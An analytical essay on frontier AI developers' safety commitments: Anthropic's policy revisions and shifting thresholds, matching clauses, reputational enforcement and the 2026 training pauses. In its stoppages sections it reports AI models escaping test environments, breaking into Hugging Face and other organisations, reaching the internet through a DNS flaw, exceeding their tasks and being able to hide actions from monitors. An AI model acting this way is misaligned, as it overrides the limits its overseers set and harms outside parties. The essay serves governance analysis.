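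Anthropic kept the existing ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy and a channel for staff to report breaches. The main additions were regular Risk Reports, in which the company has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, with outside review in some cases. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safety work, which it calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

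In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. Its main argument, according to GovAI, was that the danger depends on all frontier developers, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind without making the world safe. One executive told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument that stopping alone can backfire depends on how the risks from different systems combine.

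Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before it had to choose between stopping and breaking its word over any model. That was more honest than waiting until a model reached the threshold and then abruptly amending the policy. But it also means that a company can weaken a promise well before it has to keep it, as soon as it sees what it would probably have to give up.

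A board member wrote that the new approach avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. The phrase refers to Ulysses, whose sailors bound him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and it is the standard illustration of a commitment device. Anthropic was never bound in this way, because its board could always amend the policy. The February change did, however, remove a standard that outsiders could have accused Anthropic of breaking. If Anthropic had gone ahead without adequate safeguards in 2025, it would have had to invoke the escape clause, amend the policy or break it. It can now go ahead in some of the same circumstances and still comply with the policy.

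### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Appendix A, which deals with competitors, still contains some promises to delay. The firm promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If a model crossed only the weapons thresholds, Anthropic would have to provide the safeguards in its plans, but the appendix would not require it to delay.

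| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
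| Strong evidence that one of them has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |
| Too little to tell which case applies | To use its best judgment |

The first three rows are Anthropic's scenarios. The fourth is a situation they don't cover, and Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

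This gap is probably large, because one careless competitor is enough to cancel the second promise. Suppose four competitors have a highly capable model, and each has a 70 percent chance of being able to show that its risks are under control. If these chances are independent, all four can do so only 24 percent of the time. In the other 76 percent of cases, Anthropic's promise to delay doesn't apply, even if three of the four can show that their risks are under control.

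The promise to delay while in the lead is also short-lived. If the nearest competitor is four months behind and keeps its pace during the delay, the promise lapses in less than four months, because by then Anthropic's lead will no longer be significant.

The burden of proof has also moved. Under the second version, Anthropic had to hold back if it could not show that its model was far enough from a threshold or that its safeguards were adequate. Under the appendix, it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about other companies, whose models and safeguards it mostly sees from outside. Doubt about competitors therefore usually leaves the company free to go ahead, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies.

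In April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company may consider pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover. In the current wording, it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent that no event triggers, and a company could honour it by seriously considering a pause and then deciding against it. Anthropic regarded the change as mostly a clarification.

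Anthropic did later pause some of its work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that the company had also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up.

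The appendix did not require the earlier pause, since Anthropic had not yet designated any model as crossing the research threshold. A company that stops when it is not required to shows some willingness to make sacrifices. But outsiders could not have predicted either pause from the policy, nor can they tell from it how long a pause will last. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, made this point to Fortune (2026), calling for predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

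### Moving the line

A developer can also loosen a promise by changing only the threshold that triggers it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research had five wordings between October 2024 and July 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split a single threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up effective scaling, which is roughly the growth in computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms.

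Anthropic rewrote the threshold in version 3.0, and 37 days later, in version 3.1, it made what it called "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent. By then the entry-level test was gone. The threshold would now be met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had dramatically accelerated for reasons probably related to automation. Replacing a whole research staff is a far higher bar than replacing a beginner. However, much of the concern at the lower level was that AI systems might sabotage the company from inside, and version 3 covers sabotage under a separate heading.

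The acceleration test changed again in July. To meet it under version 3.1, from April, Anthropic had to observe or expect twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI. Under version 3.4, the rate must also be twice the fastest that the company has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Both versions require that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling. Under version 3.1 it was enough that the trend "could lead" to still greater acceleration, but under version 3.4 this must seem likely.

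Suppose capabilities have never advanced faster than 10 points a year without AI's help. A chip shortage would now cut the pace to 5, but AI does so much of the research that it stays at 10. The doubling has happened under the April wording, because 10 is twice 5, but not under the July wording, which would require a pace of 20.

Anthropic gave this kind of case as its reason for the change. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate. Progress may stay steady if other obstacles keep cancelling out AI's contribution. It is reasonable to want to measure the acceleration itself, but in the example AI is already doubling research output, and the shortage of chips is hiding it. If the shortage ended, the pace could jump to 20, and the company would learn that it had crossed the threshold only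 as the jump was happening.

A threshold can drift upwards like this even when everyone acts in good faith. Anthropic says the concept "has proven difficult to operationalize", and each revision addresses a real difficulty. But the difficulties that come up near a threshold tend to be cases where the existing wording would trigger it and the people applying it think it should not. The company is likely to notice fewer of the opposite cases, where the wording fails to trigger a threshold that should have been crossed, because they cause it no inconvenience.

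### Met by expectation

Anthropic had to apply the July wording to a close call almost at once. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. The report concluded that the leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to a private version, calculated from the figures there that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that they had not.

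A gap of 1.5 percent means very little here. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's wider study of Anthropic put the recent acceleration at about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' findings and thought the threshold looked already crossed. With a range that wide, a developer could defend saying either that it had crossed the threshold or that it hadn't.

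In November, Anthropic changed its answer on whether it had met the threshold. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in an amended prospectus on 2 November it warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it stated that it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared the successive public filings and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

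Anthropic was cautious, to its credit, in declaring the threshold met on the basis of a forecast rather than waiting for benchmark results, which arrive after the research that produced them. It is much less clear what the declaration obliges the company to do. Its plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development and systematic checks on how its models behave, but they do not include stopping.

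Appendix A's firm promises apply only if Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to develop one. Anthropic had met the threshold as a company, but the day before the filing it wrote that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met it, though it was uncertain. If the future models Anthropic has in mind are imminent and no competitor is close to having one, the appendix requires a delay until the company can make a strong case for safety. It requires no delay if a competitor is close and careless. In the filing, Anthropic wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications".

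Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work, had promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outsiders will need that report because only Anthropic knows which models it had in mind and how far behind it believes its competitors are.

### Karnofsky's case and its critics

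Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after writing the Carnegie Endowment primer, made the case for the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that people become reluctant to declare a threshold crossed when the consequences are severe, which resembles Schelling's warning about limits that are a matter of degree. Anthropic may assess itself more honestly when less is at stake.

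The declaration in November fits this claim well. Anthropic conceded that it had met the most important threshold in its policy, at a time when the concession did not clearly require a halt. But the declaration also fits the critics' view that the company can be candid because so little follows. To tell the two apart, it would help to know whether Anthropic's candour changes any decision in which it has much to lose. The release pause three weeks later may be such a case, although the timing alone doesn't show that the declaration led to it.

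Karnofsky also describes a grey zone in which nobody has shown a model to be either safe or dangerous. Tests for dangerous abilities are so inconclusive that a model can stay in this zone for a long time. A strict policy requires the developer to stop for that whole time, on evidence unlikely to persuade its investors or competitors.

One reply is that a commitment matters most in the grey zone, where it is unclear whether a model is dangerous. If everyone agreed that a model was dangerous, its developer would have plenty of other reasons not to release it. Opus 4 was in the grey zone in May 2025, and the old policy worked because it put the burden on Anthropic to show that the model did not need the safeguards.

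Karnofsky counts the ASL-3 work as a success for the policy, which he says forced the work. This is awkward for the rest of his case, because the version that forced it had the hard requirement. His best answer is that the ASL-3 safeguards were achievable. People work harder to meet a requirement that is within reach, but one they cannot meet leads to either a halt or a rewrite, and Anthropic thought a halt would do more harm than good. A requirement to protect model weights against the best-funded states may well be unachievable.

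It is too early to know whether softer goals can force work in the same way, but one early result is encouraging. Anthropic set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 for finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. But the company chose the goal, had moderate confidence from the start that it could reach it, and graded the result itself. A goal that conflicted with a product launch would be a better test.

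Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and other critics there had heard that the policy bound the company. Their complaint does not depend on whether the new policy is wiser, because people may have taken jobs at Anthropic or spoken up for it based on what they had heard, and cannot undo that now. Anthropic can answer that it always meant the policy to be a living document. Karnofsky adds that his hopes did not rely on "commitments being ironclad". He wanted companies to try out practices that governments could later adopt as a minimum. If governments proved unwilling, the voluntary practices might be the best anyone could get.

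Those are good reasons to write a flexible policy, but they don't address the complaint. If the policy's designers considered it flexible while outsiders believed it was firm, the designers were best placed to correct the misunderstanding.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is more concerned with what Anthropic will do next. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he reads the prospectus as showing that the company will not slow frontier AI development unilaterally, that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. On that reading, the threshold marks what Anthropic is telling investors it must achieve.

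Anthropic's chief executive gives a different assurance in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. He believes AI can be built safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of how the company would discover that it was wrong or why it would then stop.

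Amodei's strongest reply is that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz grants that the company sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term sacrifice, but says that at other times it does not. This mixed record is a reason to give some weight to the current leaders' judgment, but it is weak evidence of what their successors would do, or what the same leaders would do if stopping meant giving up ten times as much.

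GovAI's assessment of version 3.0 is mixed, and the text supports it. Anthropic must now explain its reasoning to the public more fully and say so whenever it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If it relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument to go ahead, it must describe how its competitors compare, set out the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must then both approve. These rules make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they don't prevent Anthropic from training the model once it has documented all this.

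### Matching the laxest rival

Other developers have made their safeguards depend on competitors too. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

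Google DeepMind's clause, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, was shorter and looser. The company described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It could hold off on adopting them without citing a particular event or announcing the decision.

Under Anthropic's current policy, a careless competitor can release Anthropic from its promise to delay until its safeguards are good enough, but does not reduce the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself.

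These clauses cause trouble when several companies have them, even though each sounds reasonable for one company. Suppose firm A's safeguards score 90 out of 100, firm B's score 60, and firm C's score 10. A and B each have a policy that lets them match a laxer competitor whose models are about as capable as their own. C has no policy.

At first C is far behind and nothing happens. Then C catches up with B, and B uses its clause to drop from 60 to 10. A is still well ahead of C, so it can't use C's carelessness to justify lowering its own score. But A's nearest competitor is B, which now scores 10, and A's clause lets it match B. All three firms end up at 10, although C never came close to A.

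Gentler clauses slow the decline without changing much. If each firm has to stay 5 points above the competitor it is responding to, B stops at 15 and A at 20. If A and B only move to the average of the other two firms, A drops from 90 to 35, then B from 60 to 22.5, then A to about 16 and B to about 13. Both keep approaching C's score of 10, because C never moves. Anthropic justified its rewrite by warning that if careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but under matching clauses those developers set the safeguards as well.

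OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not meaningfully raise the overall risk may not prevent this, because each step may pass the test. Suppose attackers need only one badly guarded model, and C's gives them a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance rises to 5.3 percent when B drops its safeguards and to 5.5 percent when A follows. A and B can each truthfully claim to have added very little.

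Now suppose C goes out of business. A marginal-risk argument that was true while C existed has left A and B with weak safeguards, so the risk barely falls. Nearly all of it would disappear if both firms tightened their safeguards, but if only one did, the risk would again barely fall, so each can cite the other as a reason not to act.

Firms can also match each other's improvements. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's clearly better safeguard when doing so would be no more of a burden for Anthropic than it was for the competitor. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If this effect is strong, A may stay at 90 because it would lose good staff by lowering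 its standards. The effect is probably weaker on a firm like C, which may not be competing for the same people.

The slide stops if a firm sets a minimum that it will keep to whatever others do. If B had promised never to go below 50, A could not have used B to justify going lower. Anthropic's plan to maintain its ASL-3 protections or better sets such a minimum for the weapons risks those protections cover. But the board can amend the plan, and outsiders may get no warning because Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

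## Reputation as the penalty

A company that rewrites its own safety policy still faces public judgment. That judgment works as a penalty only if outsiders can tell that the company broke its promise, care that it did, and can take away something the company values.

Any of these steps can fail, and the penalty requires all three. In the earlier example, a developer would gain 6 by breaking its promise to pause, but a fairly patient one would lose 8 in goodwill, so it paused. That assumed the loss was certain. If each step has a 90 percent chance of happening, all three happen only 73 percent of the time. The expected loss is then about 5.8, which is less than the gain of 6, so the developer does better by breaking its promise.

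### From a broken promise to a lost customer

Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model, but they usually can't see whether the safeguards were ready or whether training really stopped. Even basic facts about how a company is organised can be hard to establish. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, followed one such dispute in August 2026. The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. Outsiders who can't settle whether a team exists are unlikely to be able to judge the quality of its tests.

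People who do find out that a company has dropped a safety commitment may not mind. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a report that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about the dangers of AI, though another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. Investors who wanted less talk of danger would be unlikely to punish a company for dropping a promise to pause. A company may not get much credit for keeping such a promise, either. After OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had halted some training, Axios ran an article headlined *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), wording that usually implies defeat.

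Reputation penalizes a broken promise only if somebody acts on it. A business customer that disapproves may still need the best model available, and the nearest alternative may come from a developer that never promised anything. An engineer who resigns in protest gives up a good salary, and the company may barely notice one departure. It would notice a hundred people leaving together, but each of them would have to trust the others to go. Staff are still probably the audience developers have most reason to fear, since good researchers are scarce and rivals want them.

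Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy gives some idea of how strong these last two steps are, because the company published the new version itself and nobody had to discover the change. Anthropic may have lost recruits and goodwill that nobody has counted, but the criticism did not stop it from preparing to sell shares, and it has not restored the promise. The penalty for breaking a promise in secret could well be larger, since that would be worse than amending one openly.

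Reputational penalties can also fall on the wrong companies. A developer that never published a policy can't be caught breaking it, and a developer that reports its own failures gives critics more evidence to use against it than one that stays silent. A stronger penalty therefore gives companies more reason to make vague promises and disclose little.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing their models before release, securing them and earning public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the sixteen companies kept their commitments.

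The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them. A company that promised to empower its trust and safety teams, for instance, could claim success on almost any facts. The researchers began by dividing the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. They then looked for evidence in what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and news reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

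The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, equivalent to 25 of 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13 percent, equivalent to 4. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored nothing. The three indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Scores were low partly because the White House asked the same things of companies that hardly develop models, but Meta, which does develop them, also scored nothing.

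The scores in this study measure how much outsiders could confirm, so a zero doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish the kind of information the study looked for, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. The scores are discouraging as a measure of what outsiders can confirm, because a research team that reviewed hundreds of documents could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

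High scores are hard to interpret too, since OpenAI might have done the same testing without signing anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report, perhaps six months later, what they did under each commitment and especially what they changed because of it. They also want future promises to be precise and to suit the kind of company that makes them. The July 2023 text, for example, covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released. Under a literal reading, a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had promised very little about its models. In September, when the White House announced the next eight signatories, it changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

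### Scoring the safety policies

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had acted on their promises. In their December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues instead scored the content of twelve companies' frontier safety policies. The median score was 18 percent, and scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn from accidents, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

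The field's youth only partly explains the low scores. A company that copied the best published policy on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where copying the best would give 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Only Anthropic documents something like a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies score zero on internal audit.

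Vague risk limits, though, probably do the most to weaken reputation as a penalty. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will accept, often using words such as "severe" without a number or a test. Revisions cause a similar problem, because outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of changes with its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

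The study includes a warning that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. A company's score could be too low if it never wrote down its careful habits, or too high if its staff ignore a good policy. A company can also raise its score just by writing a better document. OpenAI led the first ranking and Anthropic the second, yet both had to disclose in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Axios wrote that August that every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents.

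### The stoppages of 2026

The two companies' next actions are better evidence than either ranking. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. Other halts followed, several connected with Astra, a more capable model OpenAI had not yet released.

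| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks | Delay, plus new monitoring that uses about 20 percent of the computing power it monitors |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same incident, and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities | Until 28 August | Delay to future versions of Astra |
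| Astra work that fell short of a new security standard | Internal tests of Astra's cyber abilities | From 7 August, ending at different times for different projects | A 59 percent cut in chips for Astra-class models in the following week |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days, to 1 October | Eleven days of frontier training |
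| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Still held back on 18 November | Revenue from a planned October release |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments and external cyber evaluations | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Several weeks for the training environments | Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, is the main account of the first two halts. By then the company had also acted on Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended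 systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore paused any Astra work that did not meet its stricter security standard. This if-then commitment worked roughly as written. OpenAI acted before it had established that the model crossed the relevant threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 in 2025.

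On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and judged the safeguards good enough for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

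OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It kept the most advanced cyber abilities for selected testers. The rest of the model went first to a limited set of organisations and would reach paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

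The next halt came less than three weeks later. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that on 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in the settings of DNS, the internet's address system, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents succeeded, partly through previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before restarting. The Russian outlet The Insider, in *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, says the halt came amid reports that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. The DNS incident and these reports may both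 have contributed to the halt.

OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was also holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, Reuters had reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed break-ins by its models during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 19 August, Axios reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a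 pause like OpenAI's. The report named only OpenAI as pausing work, so a reader that day would not have guessed that Anthropic had also paused training or was about to.

### How much the stoppages prove

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 showed that a leading developer can stop training a valuable model because it is dangerous, which sceptics could doubt before that year. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, and it gave up a product launch. It has not said how much money the pause cost. Forlini reports a figure of $4 million to $15 million, but that is an outside estimate of what the company spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

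The halts probably set OpenAI back less than their number suggests, because a developer that stops one project can work on another. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that when OpenAI cut the chips assigned to Astra-class models by about 59 percent, it raised the number assigned to other models by about 17 percent, which made up for most of the drop. If "most" means more than half, the total number of assigned chips fell by less than 11 percent. OpenAI still lost time on its best model, which matters in a race.

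The training halts with known lengths were also short. Eleven days or two weeks is a small part of even a four-month lead. These halts fit Barro and Gordon's finding that reputation can sustain a modest promise, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a developer would stop for a year.

OpenAI had selfish reasons to do much of this work. A company whose models can break out of its research systems risks lawsuits, stolen weights and sabotage of its own projects, so it would want to fix those systems even if it didn't care about the public. A harder test would be a model that is safe for its developer to train but dangerous to everyone else once it is on sale. The release of Astra came closest to that, and OpenAI went ahead after 27 days. That may well have been the right decision, since OpenAI spent the time on safeguards that did well in its own tests.

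OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations. The company restarted its largest run after meeting requirements it had drawn up itself over the preceding weeks. In the post announcing the two-week pause, it also said it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, notes that most of the document dates from 2023, so a revision may be overdue. But the change means outsiders will have to judge OpenAI's next decision by a different standard.

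A commitment that depends on a developer's own estimate of a model's capabilities also fails when that estimate is too low. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Several of the halts came after incidents that were already public or soon would be. Fear for its reputation may have helped to stop OpenAI in July, but a developer moved mainly by that fear would respond only to dangers that make the news. The best evidence that OpenAI also responds to other dangers is its decision of 7 August and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Both began with the company's own tests, whose results outsiders would probably never have seen if it had kept quiet. The shelving is especially informative because the delay was longer and OpenAI had a product to sell.

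Outsiders had to take most of this on trust. OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it was over, and neither of its posts about the hold on its largest run gave a starting date. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

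No one can calculate how often developers stop when their promises require it. The public hears about the halts that companies announce, but is much less likely to hear about a meeting where some staff wanted to stop and the company carried on.

One remedy would be to publish the conditions for a restart in advance. On 28 September, during its second halt, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. By 18 November it reported that it had introduced safety cases as a process. If OpenAI published them before each restart, outsiders could see when it had restarted too early by its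 own standard, and doing so would damage its reputation more.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI made the newest promise of this kind when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*, 2026).

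A promise that is only morally binding relies on reputation. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by providing for an outside auditor to examine each company's conduct. How much this helps will depend on who sees the auditor's findings. If they go only to the company's board, the public will be little better placed than Wang and colleagues were when they searched company websites for proof. If the auditor publishes them, including the unfavourable ones, a breach will be much easier to spot.

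Somebody would still have to care about the breach and act on it. The White House is the most obvious candidate, since it can withdraw government contracts and political favour, which all six companies have reason to value. But a president who wants faster progress may be reluctant to punish a company for moving too fast, and a successor may take little interest in a predecessor's accord. Nobody has formally cancelled the 2023 commitments, but the Biden administration left office without setting up any way to monitor them.

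## Vetoes and default stops inside a company

The public judges a company after it has acted. A company that wants to bind itself earlier can give a veto to someone other than its chief executive, much as governments let an independent central banker set interest rates. In the earlier example, a developer lost 6 by pausing at its threshold. A trustee who owns no shares and doesn't depend on the company's sales loses none of that, and so has much less reason to break the promise.

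Giving a trustee the power to refuse helps only if the trustee can use it. Whoever appoints and removes the trustee can choose someone agreeable or replace someone who causes difficulty. A trustee who hears about a dangerous test a month late can no longer refuse it. The refusal also has to hold when the people it disappoints object, and they may include nearly everyone at the company.

### Five days in November 2023

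On paper, OpenAI's board had this power in 2023. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its board controlled the for-profit company. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work better than people) benefits all of humanity. A majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

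On 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and removed Greg Brockman, the president, as chairman. Altman and Brockman were the other two directors. In its announcement, the board said it dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It didn't mention a dangerous model or a crossed safety threshold, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework only the following month. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

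After the board dismissed Altman, investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale would have let them sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

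The board gave way because it would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any staff, although nobody had legally overruled it. Microsoft's offer to hire all the staff removed most of the usual risk of joining a mass resignation, and the letter showed everyone how many others had signed. Employees who wanted to defend a safety promise would probably not have such an offer.

The episode is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board refused to release a dangerous model. The directors gave staff few details to support their decision, whereas a board with alarming test results could show them to people who understand them. Refusing a release also risks much less than dismissing a popular chief executive. A one-month delay costs one month of sales, and few employees would resign over it. This is close to Schelling's advice to divide a response into small steps.

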